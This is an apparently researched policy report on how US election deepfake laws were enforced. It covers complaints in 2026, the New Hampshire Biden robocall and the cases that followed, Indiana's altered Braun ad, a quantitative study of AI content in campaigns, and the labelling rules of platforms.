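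Someone also has to notice the deepfake and know that it might be illegal, and the voters it fools are the people least likely to complain. The known complaints came mostly from candidates and people close to them. West's accuser worked for a rival, and Brim-Edwards' accuser had donated to her campaign. Mary Doyle, who complained about Lockwood, was running for Congress in a neighbouring district and learned about the law only because she was a candidate. An ordinary resident who received a deceptive flyer in a county with no local newspaper would probably never have heard of the law.

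The complainant or the agency then has to show how the material was made. The Brim-Edwards picture was an unusually easy case. Its metadata contained the label "made with Google AI", and two online detectors also indicated AI use. Even so, a donor to the committee told OPB that the volunteer responsible had edited it in Photoshop, not with AI.

Genuine recordings can also be mistaken for deepfakes. That same October, Oregon Democrats denounced a viral recording of a candidate in Washington County as a deepfake, but the evidence for this proved unreliable, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026). An agency that acts quickly on such a claim risks penalising someone for a genuine recording.

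Identifying the maker is simple when a registered committee has paid for an advertisement, but much harder with an ordinary post. The volunteer who designed the "Don't Rank Julia" website would not give a name. Vermont's attorney general used a law that took effect in 2026 to investigate a video of a congresswoman being dropped into a dumpster. The office had to ask Hank Poitras, who had posted the video, whether he had made it or only shared it. Robinson (2026) reports in *Content creator ‘Planet Hank’ sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe* that the office offered to close the case if he brought the video into compliance, probably by adding a caption. Poitras sued instead. Charles (2026) reports in *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate*, an article on a conservative news site, that a federal judge had blocked the investigation by September.

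None of the 2026 disputes seems to have depended on whether the accused intended to deceive. The accused argued instead that the material was satire, that nobody would believe it, or that it was not AI. In Colorado, the satire argument defeated a complaint even though the label clearly broke the rules. Intent still looks like a serious obstacle under the laws as written, particularly in Texas, where prosecutors must show intent to deceive and would probably need a campaign's messages or a witness from inside it.

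State laws may also not cover federal races. Michigan's legislators meant their label rule to cover them, but it is part of the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, whose definition of a candidate excludes people running for federal office. Michigan officials are not applying the rule to federal candidates and are still reviewing whether it covers outside groups that spend money on federal races. The Brink complaint could fail for this reason alone. Oregon's officials evidently think their own law does cover federal candidates, since Lockwood was running for Congress when he posted his videos. If Michigan's reading is right, the label rules in any other states with similar definitions never applied to the presidential candidates who appeared in many of the best-known deepfakes of 2024.

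Finally, a state may gain little from winning a case. In Michigan, an agency could spend months on an investigation to collect $250. Oregon's limit is $10,000, but the state has to persuade a judge to impose the penalty. The risk of being sued further discourages enforcement. Vermont's first high-profile investigation under its law led to a constitutional challenge within weeks, and in September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its AI law against a political committee and a former legislator, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

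### Deterrence or weak enforcement

There may be so few cases because the laws deterred people, because enforcement was weak, or because hardly anyone wanted to make the kind of deepfake the laws cover. *AI Political Ads Are Proliferating in Vermont, but Are Clearly Fakes* (Flanders, 2026) reports that Vermont campaigns used AI advertisements widely in 2026 but, as of late October, had not tried to pass them off as real. Officials have no grounds to prosecute such obvious fakes, whether or not the law deters anyone.

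Deterrence probably affected some campaigns. In June 2026, Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, released an advertisement in which an AI version of the state's attorney general disclosed the use of AI with the words "Michigan law requires me to tell you." He evidently knew the rule and followed it, although he made a joke of it. Campaigns with lawyers may obey a law that nobody enforces, because a complaint is embarrassing even if the fine is small.

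Two of the accused also backed down before any official ruled. Patrick's campaign removed its advertisements, and "Don't Rank Julia" took the photograph off its website after OPB told a donor about the complaint, though the photograph was still on Instagram the next day. But bad publicity can have the same effect without a statute. In 2024, in a state with no election deepfake law, the apparent fakes of Mark Walker came down after a newspaper asked about them.

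The penalties were probably too small and too unlikely to deter a campaign that expected to gain from a deepfake. Suppose that leaving off the label is worth $5,000 to a campaign. In Michigan, the campaign would come out ahead on a first offence even if punishment were certain. In Oregon, where the maximum fine is $10,000, it would expect to gain unless the chance of receiving the full fine were greater than one in two. Oregon had imposed no penalties by the spring of 2026, two years after its law passed. Jail in Minnesota or Texas is a much more serious threat, but only to someone who thinks a prosecutor might bring a case.

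Few deepfakes in 2024 fell under the laws, most of the laws were less than a year old, and many candidates and voters had probably not heard of them. This largely explains the lack of cases that year. Weak enforcement is a better explanation for 2026, when AI content was much more common and candidates complained, but most of their complaints led to no action before the vote.

R Street's analysts would not regard this as a failure, because they argue that the public, not officials, should judge whether campaign claims are true. Cowles' ruling may weaken whatever deterrence Colorado's law had, because campaign lawyers can now cite a case in which an inadequate label carried no penalty once the hearing officer accepted that the video was satire.

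## The Biden robocall in New Hampshire and the use of older laws

The fake Biden robocall was the best-known election deepfake of 2024. New Hampshire had no election deepfake law yet, so officials and voters relied on older laws about telephones, voting and impersonation. The case gives a rough idea of what a state can do without one.

### The calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the robocall in a weekend. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how he emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician on the morning of Saturday, 20 January 2024. The magician used ElevenLabs voice-cloning software and sent back two audio versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 for them.

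The fake Biden complained of Republican "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", though voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

Kramer also wanted the calls to seem local. He found a phone number in federal campaign filings and had it appear on caller ID. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. A calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, with the last at 7:12 p.m. Confused voters called Sullivan throughout her dinner. She complained to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning, and the office announced an investigation that day.

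Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because they showed a false number. But a telephone industry group soon traced many of them to the carrier Lingo Telecom, and on 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. The magician told NBC News about Kramer's role on 23 February, and Kramer admitted it three days later. He said he had wanted to show that AI needed regulation.

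| Proceeding | Main legal basis | Outcome | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | Caller-ID authentication rules | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | 213 |
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine, September 2024 | 249 |
| League of Women Voters against two calling firms | Voting Rights Act, telephone law, state election law | Consent judgment, May 2025 | 488 |
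| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonation of a candidate | Acquittal, June 2025 | 509 |
| League of Women Voters against Kramer | Same as for the calling firms | $22,500 and an injunction, November 2025 | 670 |

### The federal fines

The FCC fined Kramer for the false phone number, not for the fake voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on what the caller says, although the FCC treated the cloned voice as further evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people.

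The FCC started from its usual $1,000 per call and doubled it because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. It applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. The same rate for all 9,581 calls would have come to about $19 million.

Lingo's offence was more technical. American carriers rate each call by how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. According to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*, Lingo gave these calls the top rating without checking for itself whether its customer's clients had a right to the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine and settled for $1 million in four instalments, plus a plan for stricter checks.

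Kramer appears never to have paid his fine. He had 30 days to pay, and on 3 December 2024 the FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department for collection. A year later he was still refusing to pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Robocall fines commonly go unpaid. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) lists ten unpaid cases that the agency had referred since 2018, including Kramer's, and states that the government collected nothing in 2024 under the section of law that covers robocalls and false caller ID. The trade site Commsrisk quotes an earlier FCC report that nothing was collected in referred cases in 2022 or the first eleven months of 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says Congress could give the FCC more power to collect the penalties itself.

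### What the federal agencies decided about AI

On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The act generally forbids calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. Recipients can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

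The ruling attracted a lot of attention but made little difference to this case. As Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) points out, neither of the FCC's proposed fines relied on the AI voice. The Biden message was also a recording, so the law's restriction on prerecorded voices already applied to it. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, which may not play a recording.

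It could also matter for future campaigns. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with AI voices without consent, but a spokesperson said there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

The Federal Election Commission also relied on existing law. In September 2024 it declined to write the rule on deepfakes that Public Citizen had petitioned for, and instead issued a statement that the federal ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies whatever technology someone uses. But that ban covers only candidates and the people who work for them. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but he and the Phillips campaign both said the campaign had no part in the calls. If that is true, the ban would not have covered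 him. It also would not normally cover an independent PAC like the one that posted the apparent fakes of Mark Walker.

### The acquittal

New Hampshire charged Kramer in May 2024 with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate over calls to 13 residents of four counties, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024). Eleven counts of each went to trial in Belknap County. Kramer faced decades in prison. He admitted organising the calls and testified that they were his "one good deed this year". The jury acquitted him on all counts on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

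The defence argued that the laws did not apply to what Kramer had done. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early primary date, and the state had voted early anyway. Kramer's lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll and said the voter suppression law did not cover it. They also denied that he had impersonated a candidate, since Biden had not put his name on the ballot. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* notes that Biden still won as a write-in, and that the party dropped its threat not to seat the state's delegates.

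Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether these arguments persuaded the jurors or whether they sympathised with Kramer's stated motive. Neither legal argument depends on AI, since a defendant who had hired an impressionist could have made both.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that encourages voting, sued in March 2024 with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. All three voters had recognised the voice as fake and voted anyway. The plaintiffs relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, two New Hampshire laws about political calls, and section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing voters.

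The calling firms, Voice Broadcasting and its sister company Life Corporation, settled. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters". They also agreed to have an employee listen to each recorded message before sending it, and to require a signed statement for every caller number. These checks may be the most useful result of the affair, because they could stop a similar robocall before it goes out, at least if the person behind it uses the same firms.

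Kramer never appeared in court, so he lost by default. In the *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the magistrate judge calculated damages for each voter of $500 under the federal telephone law and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. She tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly, citing the FCC's findings as evidence. His acquittal did not prevent him from being held liable, since the civil case involved different statutes and a civil plaintiff has to prove less than a prosecutor.

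The final order of 21 November 2025 also barred Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. He told reporters he would not pay the $22,500 either, but a court can punish him if he breaks the injunction, so the ban may restrain him more than the money does.

The judgment is weaker precedent than the League suggested when it called it a "critical precedent". When a defendant defaults, the court accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and hears no opposing argument. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under section 11(b), a point on which courts disagree. An earlier ruling in the case is better support for future plaintiffs. When the calling firms asked the court to dismiss the suit, it held, over their objections, that a deceptive robocall could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

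### Whether older laws are enough

The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That’s the point* argues for relying on older laws. Prosecutors charged Kramer without an AI law, but they lost the case.

Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that conduct that is lawful without AI should generally stay lawful with it, and that unlawful conduct should generally stay unlawful. A law that defines AI narrowly lets a liar switch to another tool, while one that defines it broadly could cover ordinary photo editing. They would instead punish specific deceptions, such as lies about when and how to vote, impersonation of candidates, fabricated endorsements and hidden funding. Their proposal would punish only people who knew the message was false and intended to deceive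 voters or keep them from voting. They acknowledge the acquittal but deny that it shows a need for laws about AI. Where existing law has gaps, they would extend it to cover the conduct, whatever tool was used.

The New Hampshire case mostly supports this argument. The state could close both gaps Kramer's lawyers used by defining "election" to include any primary the state holds and "candidate" to include anyone with an active write-in campaign. These changes wouldn't mention AI and would also cover human impressionists. One of the state laws in the League's suit already avoids the second gap because it forbids misrepresenting the origin of a call that contains any information about a candidate or party.

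But the case is weak evidence that existing law is enough for deepfakes in general, because Kramer used the telephone. The FCC and the court ordered him to pay only for breaking laws on phone calls. If he had posted the same recording on Facebook, he would have faced only the criminal charges that failed and the Voting Rights Act claim, which brought the voters no damages. His message was also unusual because it told people not to vote. Most political deepfakes praise or attack a candidate, which voter suppression laws do not normally cover. The apparent fakes of Mark Walker, for example, involved neither a phone call nor an instruction to stay home.

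The remedies were also slow. The calls were over in about an hour, and the first penalty came seven months later. Only news coverage and official warnings could have helped voters before the primary, and neither needed a new law. A deepfake law would probably not have worked any faster, judging by the complaints of 2026.

### What New Hampshire's later laws would have added

New Hampshire's election deepfake law took effect on 1 August 2024. *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)* (AGORA, 2024) forbids distributing an unlabeled AI-made deepfake within 90 days of an election if the distributor knows or should know it is a deepfake. A short audio message must include a spoken label at the beginning and the end.

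Kramer's robocall would have met most of these conditions. It used AI, he knew it was fake, the primary was two days away, and the recording had no label. But the law covers only deepfakes of "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot", and Biden's name was not on the ballot. Kramer could have made much the same argument as at his trial, although a judge might read "on the state or local ballot" as describing only parties, which would leave Biden covered as a candidate.

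Even if the law had applied, it would have added little. Only the depicted candidate or official can sue, so the three voters and the League could not have used it. An injunction would have come after the last call, and Biden, who won the primary, would have had trouble proving any loss. The law itself provides no fine or jail term. Kramer had gone ahead despite the risk of a felony conviction, apparently because he expected nobody to find him, so the threat of a private lawsuit would hardly have stopped him.

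A broader law like Minnesota's might have done more. It protects any individual, so Biden's absence from the ballot would have mattered less. But Kramer could still have denied having the required intent by repeating his claim that the primary was only a straw poll.

New Hampshire also created a general deepfake felony, which took effect on 1 January 2025 and does not depend on an election. Both of Kramer's legal arguments would have failed against it. But according to Justia's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* (2024), the offence applies only if the purpose was to embarrass, defame or otherwise harm the person depicted. Kramer could have argued that he wanted to influence voters or draw attention to AI, not to hurt Biden.

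Prosecutors have since used this law in a case unrelated to elections, against Jaxen Cole, a social media personality known for motorcycle stunts. In September 2026, a jury found Cole not guilty on both counts (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*).

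## Whether campaigns labelled AI content or used less of it

The clearest documented change under an election deepfake law in 2024 was in Indiana, where Mike Braun, the Republican candidate for governor, added the required label to an altered advertisement and then stopped using the altered image. This happened without a fine, lawsuit or prosecution. Researchers who examined thousands of other campaigns found almost no labels and no convincing evidence that candidates used less AI where a law applied. But much of the material they counted would not have needed a label in any state.

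### Mike Braun's altered signs

Braun, then a US senator, was running against the Democrat Jennifer McCormick. His campaign began airing a television ad called "Hopelessly Liberal" on 30 September 2024, according to The Downballot's *Indiana Republican's ad puts fake signs into hands of Democrat's supporters*. Near the end, the ad shows McCormick with supporters holding signs that read "No Gas Stoves!" In the original newspaper photograph, nearly three dozen people hold ordinary McCormick campaign signs. The campaign spent $1 million on the ad, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Braun hits McCormick with digitally altered ad*.

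Indiana law required a label disclosing the alteration, but the first version of Braun's ad had none. That version aired about 100 times, according to the Abundance Institute, which cites a Politico report of 1 October. That day McCormick's campaign called on Braun to withdraw the ad, and Braun's campaign said it was sending television stations a labelled version. WISH-TV's *McCormick accuses Braun of doctored image in violation of new law* reports that Adam Kirsch, an adviser to McCormick, said the unlabelled version was still running in some markets. On 2 October Braun said he would replace the altered image with the original photograph, according to IPB News' *Republican Mike Braun to replace falsified image in attack ad* (2024).

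Braun's campaign said it had delivered the unlabelled version of the ad by mistake and called Braun "the first candidate to comply with this new law". Braun said the decision to alter the photograph was not his and that the ad had "looked OK" when he reviewed it. McCormick's campaign manager responded that the ad was dishonest with or without a disclaimer.

Braun's side defended the stove message by pointing to McCormick's support for the US Climate Alliance, which favours electric stoves in new buildings "where possible". Kirsch said McCormick had never endorsed a ban on gas stoves. Braun's campaign also accused her of running altered material without a label. WISH-TV compared the audio in McCormick's ad with the original interview and found the clip was very short but unaltered.

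The law almost certainly explains the label. The labelled version used the sentence that Indiana prescribes, and Braun's campaign cited the statute when it defended the ad. It is hard to see why a campaign would otherwise have put those words on an attack ad. If the campaign's account is true, it had prepared a labelled version before anyone complained. If not, it added the label within about a day of the first press report.

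It is less certain whether the law led Braun to replace the image. Indiana Public Media's *New law on digital alteration of campaign media comes into play* points out that the statute does not ban altered photographs, so Braun could lawfully have kept running the labelled version. Bad publicity probably persuaded him to drop it. The law may have made that publicity worse, because reporters could write about a candidate breaking a new statute as well as about a doctored picture. But publicity alone can be enough, as in the Walker case.

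The correction also had limits. It came after the ad had aired about a hundred times, and the campaign did not have to tell those viewers that the signs were fake. The label disclosed that elements of the ad were altered but not which ones, so viewers could not tell from it that the signs were fake. The accusation also stayed in the ad, and Braun said, "I think the content of what's in the ad will stick."

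The act gave McCormick a legal remedy. A candidate depicted in fabricated media without the required disclaimer can sue, and courts must give such cases priority (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2024). Kirsch said "all options are on the table", but no lawsuit seems to have followed, and by 2 October a judge would have had little left to order.

Indiana's law made a quick correction easier because it covers any digital alteration. It remained unclear whether anyone had used generative AI to change the signs, but Braun's campaign could not escape the law by saying that a designer had done the work by hand. Michigan's law covers only AI, so the same ad there might have led to a dispute over whether AI was used.

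The label law worked in this case, but under very favourable conditions. The ad ran on television in a close race, its sponsor was known, a national reporter noticed it, and the opponent had staff who knew the law. Most candidates for state and local office campaign with far less scrutiny.

### Labels in a sample of 12,977 candidates

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined many of these less visible campaigns in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They listed 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general, or mayor of a large city or state capital. They collected text and images from campaign websites and X accounts, and text from campaign emails. Many candidates had no website or account that the team could find, and the team could calculate an AI score for 7,144 of the 12,977.

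For text, they used Pangram, a commercial detector that gives each sample a score from 0 (no AI assistance) to 1 (entirely AI-written). It flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 samples. The team relied on outside evaluations, which found few false alarms, rather than testing Pangram on campaign text of known origin. Pangram works best on passages longer than 100 words, so its results for short X posts are less reliable than those for websites.

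The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to check about 104,600 images, and it flagged 6.1% as AI-made. They tested the model on 340 images from the earlier study of X by Chen and colleagues, which had classified half of them as AI-made. The model's results matched that classification for 78.3% of the images. Another 16.5% were false negatives (AI images it missed) and 5.2% were false positives (other images it flagged).

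These error rates are worse than they look, because the three percentages add up to 100 and so must be shares of all 340 images. The model therefore missed about 56 of the 170 AI images, or a third, and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 170, or roughly a tenth. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag about 10% of campaign images even if none were AI-made. It flagged only 6.1%, so its false-alarm rate on campaign photographs must be lower than in the test, but nobody knows how much lower. A large part of the 6.1% could still be ordinary photographs.

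The team found almost no labels. They searched the website text for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", followed up with a manual check, and found only one disclosure: "this website contains content created with artificial intelligence". Two of the researchers also looked at 505 randomly chosen X posts with images that the model had flagged. Neither the candidate nor X had labelled any of them.

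None of the 505 flagged images carried a label. With a random sample of that size, the true share of flagged images with a label is probably below 0.6%. This is much weaker evidence about whether campaigns obeyed the law. Some of the images were probably not AI-made, and many of the rest would have been illustrations or pictures of the candidate's own events. Most state laws require a label only on deceptive depictions. The missing website disclosures are even weaker evidence. The election deepfake laws cover images, audio and video, so they don't require a candidate to disclose that a chatbot drafted a page on school funding.

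Gueorguieva and colleagues accept most of this. They did not check compliance state by state, because that would have meant deciding which items were deceptive. They describe the lack of labels as only an early signal of possible non-compliance.

They also looked for indirect evidence in campaign spending reports. They matched 129 candidates to reported payments for AI tools, but only four had paid for tools that can generate images or other media. Most of the rest had bought software for calling donors, sending messages or checking grammar. Spending reports are therefore weak evidence of deepfake use, at least while campaigns can make deepfakes with free tools or through a consultant.

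### Whether candidates used less AI where a law applied

A law could also have reduced AI content without producing any labels, if candidates preferred ordinary photographs to labelled fakes. To check for this, the team scored each candidate on the amount of AI in their material. The text score is the average of the candidate's Pangram scores, with longer samples counting for more. The image score is the share of images flagged as AI. The overall score weights the two by the number of items of each type. For example, a candidate with two text samples averaging 0.10 and eight images, one of them flagged, would score 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.12.

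Comparing average scores in states with and without laws would be misleading, because the states differ in many other ways. Comparing years would be misleading too. AI use was growing while more states passed laws, and the average score for state house candidates rose from 0.057 in 2024 to 0.076 in 2025. The team therefore used a two-way fixed-effects model, which allows for both kinds of difference. In symbols, the model they describe is:

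asinh(Yᵢₛₜ) = βDᵢₛₜ + γXᵢₛₜ + αₛ + λₜ + εᵢₛₜ

- Yᵢₛₜ is the AI score of candidate *i* in state *s* and election year *t*.
- Dᵢₛₜ is 1 if the election took place after the state's law took effect, and 0 otherwise.
- Xᵢₛₜ stands for the candidate's party, funding and incumbency, whether it was a special election, and how far the district leans towards one party; γ contains the effects of these characteristics.
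- αₛ is a constant for each state, which absorbs lasting differences such as its political culture.
- λₜ is a constant for each year, which absorbs changes common to all states, such as better AI tools.
- εᵢₛₜ is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

β is the difference associated with having a law. Suppose the average score in one state rose by 0.01 after it passed a law, from 0.04 to 0.05, while the score in a state without a law rose by 0.03, from 0.04 to 0.07. Then β would be 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02. The comparison assumes that both scores would have risen by the same amount if neither state had passed a law.

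The asinh function compresses very large values but hardly changes small ones, so for scores this low, β is practically a difference in points on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Candidates | Number | Estimate of β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offices | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

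The combined estimate is negative, but its interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no effect. The same is true for state and municipal candidates. Only the federal interval excludes zero. Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude that federal candidates under a law used "modestly less" AI content, but caution that this is not evidence that the laws caused the difference.

Their caution about the federal result is justified, and "modestly" is probably the wrong word. The average score for US House candidates in 2024 was 0.062, so a reduction of 0.035 would mean the laws had cut federal candidates' AI content by more than a third, and perhaps by half. That would be a remarkable effect for laws that nobody had enforced, that cover only a small part of AI content, and that may not apply to federal candidates in some states.

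The federal comparison also has very little data from outside 2024. The study lists 956 candidates for Congress, and 938 of them ran in 2024. Everyone who ran for Congress in a given state that November faced the same law or lack of one, so these candidates alone cannot show what changed when a state introduced a law. That evidence has to come from elections in other years, and the list has only 18 candidates from those years, all in special elections for the House. According to the appendix, the regression data run into 2026, which might add a few more. If not, the result depends on a handful of unusual races, and the confidence interval probably makes it look more certain than it is.

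The team reran the federal analysis in several ways and got a similar or larger reduction each time, so the result does not depend on a particular formula. These checks can't make up for the shortage of candidates from other years.

The contrast between federal and state candidates is also doubtful. The two estimates, −0.035 and −0.026, differ by much less than the uncertainty in either, so they are not good evidence that the laws influenced candidates for Congress but not candidates for state legislatures.

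The other results also don't show that the laws had no effect. The combined interval extends down to −0.059, a drop about as large as the average state house candidate's entire score in 2024. A study this imprecise could miss a large effect, and it would almost certainly miss one limited to deceptive content. For example, if 12% of AI content consisted of realistic attacks, the share that Wack and colleagues found in their sample of deepfakes, and a law eliminated all of them, an average score of 0.060 would fall by only 0.007.

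The lack of video makes this worse, because video is the form in which a deepfake can most convincingly show a candidate speaking. The team left it out because of the computing it would have required. The data would not have included Braun's television ad or the fake Walker clips.

The study's dates for the laws are also a problem. Its list dates Michigan's law from January 2023, but the law took effect in February 2024. For California, the list includes only AB 2839, which it dates from January 2024, and omits the older disclosure law. A California candidate in 2024 would then appear to have moved from no law to a new one, although the older law still applied. If the regression used these dates, they would have made any real effect harder to detect.

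A simpler regression in the same study gives the opposite result. It adjusts for incumbency, party, funding and type of race, but controls less fully for differences between states and years. Compared with candidates under no law, those under disclosure laws scored 0.003 higher (about 6% more AI content) and those under prohibition laws scored 0.009 higher (about 15% more).

The laws probably didn't encourage candidates to use AI. Only Texas and Minnesota had prohibition laws, and both had them throughout the study, so the second figure mostly compares candidates in those two states with candidates elsewhere. Candidates in Texas may have used more AI for reasons unrelated to the law. But the sign of the estimate changes with the choice of model, which is another reason not to put much weight on the federal result.

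### Labels that platforms required

Some campaign material carried AI labels in 2024, but much of the labelling came from the rules of advertising platforms. From July 2024, Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) required advertisers to tick a box if an election ad contained synthetic or altered content that misleadingly showed real or realistic-looking people or events. Google then added the label itself to video ads on most screens and to some formats on phones. In all other formats, the advertiser had to add a prominent notice, such as "This image does not depict real events."

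Google's rule is broader than most of the state laws. It applies at any time of year, requires no intent to deceive, and covers ads that show no candidate. The state laws did not cover the picture of the crying child after Hurricane Helene, but a campaign using it in a Google election ad would have had to label it. However, the rule covers only paid ads and relies on advertisers to tick the box honestly.

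Meta has a similar rule, though Brennen and colleagues found that its downloadable ad data didn't include the labels. The law-firm alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that most social media platforms had disclosure rules for political ads by June 2026.

An AI label on a Facebook ad in Michigan is poor evidence that Michigan's law worked, because Meta's rule would have required much the same disclosure in Pennsylvania. The laws could have more effect on television, in the mail and in ordinary posts, where the platforms' advertising rules do not apply. A label's wording can also help show why it was added, as in the examples in the table.

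| Label | Where it appeared | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana's prescribed sentence | Braun's television ad, 2024 | State law |
| "Michigan law requires me to tell you" | Aric Nesbitt's ad, 2026 | State law |
| "Digitally created" | Political ads on Facebook, 2024 | Meta's rule |
| "Altered or synthetic content" | Parody of Texas politicians on YouTube, 2026 | YouTube's rule |
| "A.I. TECHNOLOGY WAS USED" | Mark Robinson parody on North Carolina television, 2024 | Sponsor's choice; the state had no law |
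| "AI generated" | Senate Republicans' ad about Chuck Schumer, 2025 | Unclear |

The YouTube example, from The Texas Tribune (2026), was a video by a parody channel that often shows public figures as children, so YouTube's labels are not limited to campaigns.

The Schumer ad shows that a fairly realistic deepfake can carry a label even when no law requires one. Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, had told a reporter during a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". No footage of the remark existed, so the Republicans generated a video of him saying it. WBUR's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025) describes a small tag in the corner of the video. Schumer was not running for office that autumn, and most state laws protect only candidates. The Republicans may have added the tag to satisfy a platform, prepare for criticism or comply with any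 state law that might apply. Without knowing their reason, nobody can attribute the label to a statute.

### Why a campaign might leave the label off

Labels seem to make voters trust the campaigns that use them less. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University showed about 1,000 people political ads with labels based on the wording in state laws. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that participants thought worse of the candidate behind an attack ad when it carried an AI label. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," the lead researcher, Scott Brennen, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

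Matthew Dempsey reached a similar result in an experiment published in 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues summarise it as finding that voters who saw an AI disclosure in campaign materials considered the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy. They suggest that candidates may therefore have a reason not to label AI content even when a law requires it.

A third experiment suggests that some of this loss has little to do with AI. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that viewers became more suspicious of the message even if the video contained no AI. Political consultants make these ads and would benefit from looser rules, so they are not neutral, but their result fits the other two. The finding raises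 a concern about laws as broad as Indiana's, which might require the same warning on a harmless edit as on an invented speech.

All three experiments measured people's opinions of material the researchers showed them. They do not establish how many votes a candidate loses because of a label in a real campaign, where many viewers would miss the small print and others would have already made up their minds.

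Still, the experiments help explain why Braun's campaign used a label while the candidates in the X sample did not. Braun had bought $1 million of television time in a close race, so someone was almost certain to notice a missing label, and the bad publicity could have lost him more support than the label would. When a state legislative candidate posts an AI image to a few hundred followers, the chance of a complaint is close to zero, so even a heavy fine would not much affect the decision to label it.

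A campaign can also leave out the altered image, as Braun eventually did, and so avoid both the label and the risk of being caught without one. A disclosure law may therefore work partly by deterring deepfakes from campaigns that expect to be caught, which would leave no labels for researchers to count. It would also give a campaign willing to break the law an advantage over an opponent who obeys it.

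Professional norms may restrain some campaigns. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey of political consultants in which only 20% of those working for Republicans, 11% of those working for Democrats and 6% of non-partisan consultants thought it ethical to produce an ad entirely with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68%, 56% and 41%. But most candidates for minor offices do not employ a consultant, and consultants who call a practice unethical in a survey may still use it in the last week of a campaign.

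### The unlabelled ads of 2026

The 2026 midterms had far more AI advertising than the 2024 campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, identified 33 AI ads by May. By early September it had found 164, backed by just under $80 million in spending (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total by 11 October at 220 videos and more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns.

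More than 70% of the 220 videos had no AI disclosure. In the September count, 69% of the ads lacked one, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. Unlabelled ads therefore cost more on average than labelled ones, so small campaigns without lawyers were not the only ones running them.

Many of the ads needed no label, so the 70% is not the share of campaigns that broke the law. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) describes AI ads in races from the US Senate contest in Kansas to one for the Missouri House, and neither state requires campaigns to disclose AI. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Michael Franz and Travis Ridout, who help run the Wesleyan project, also link the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws.

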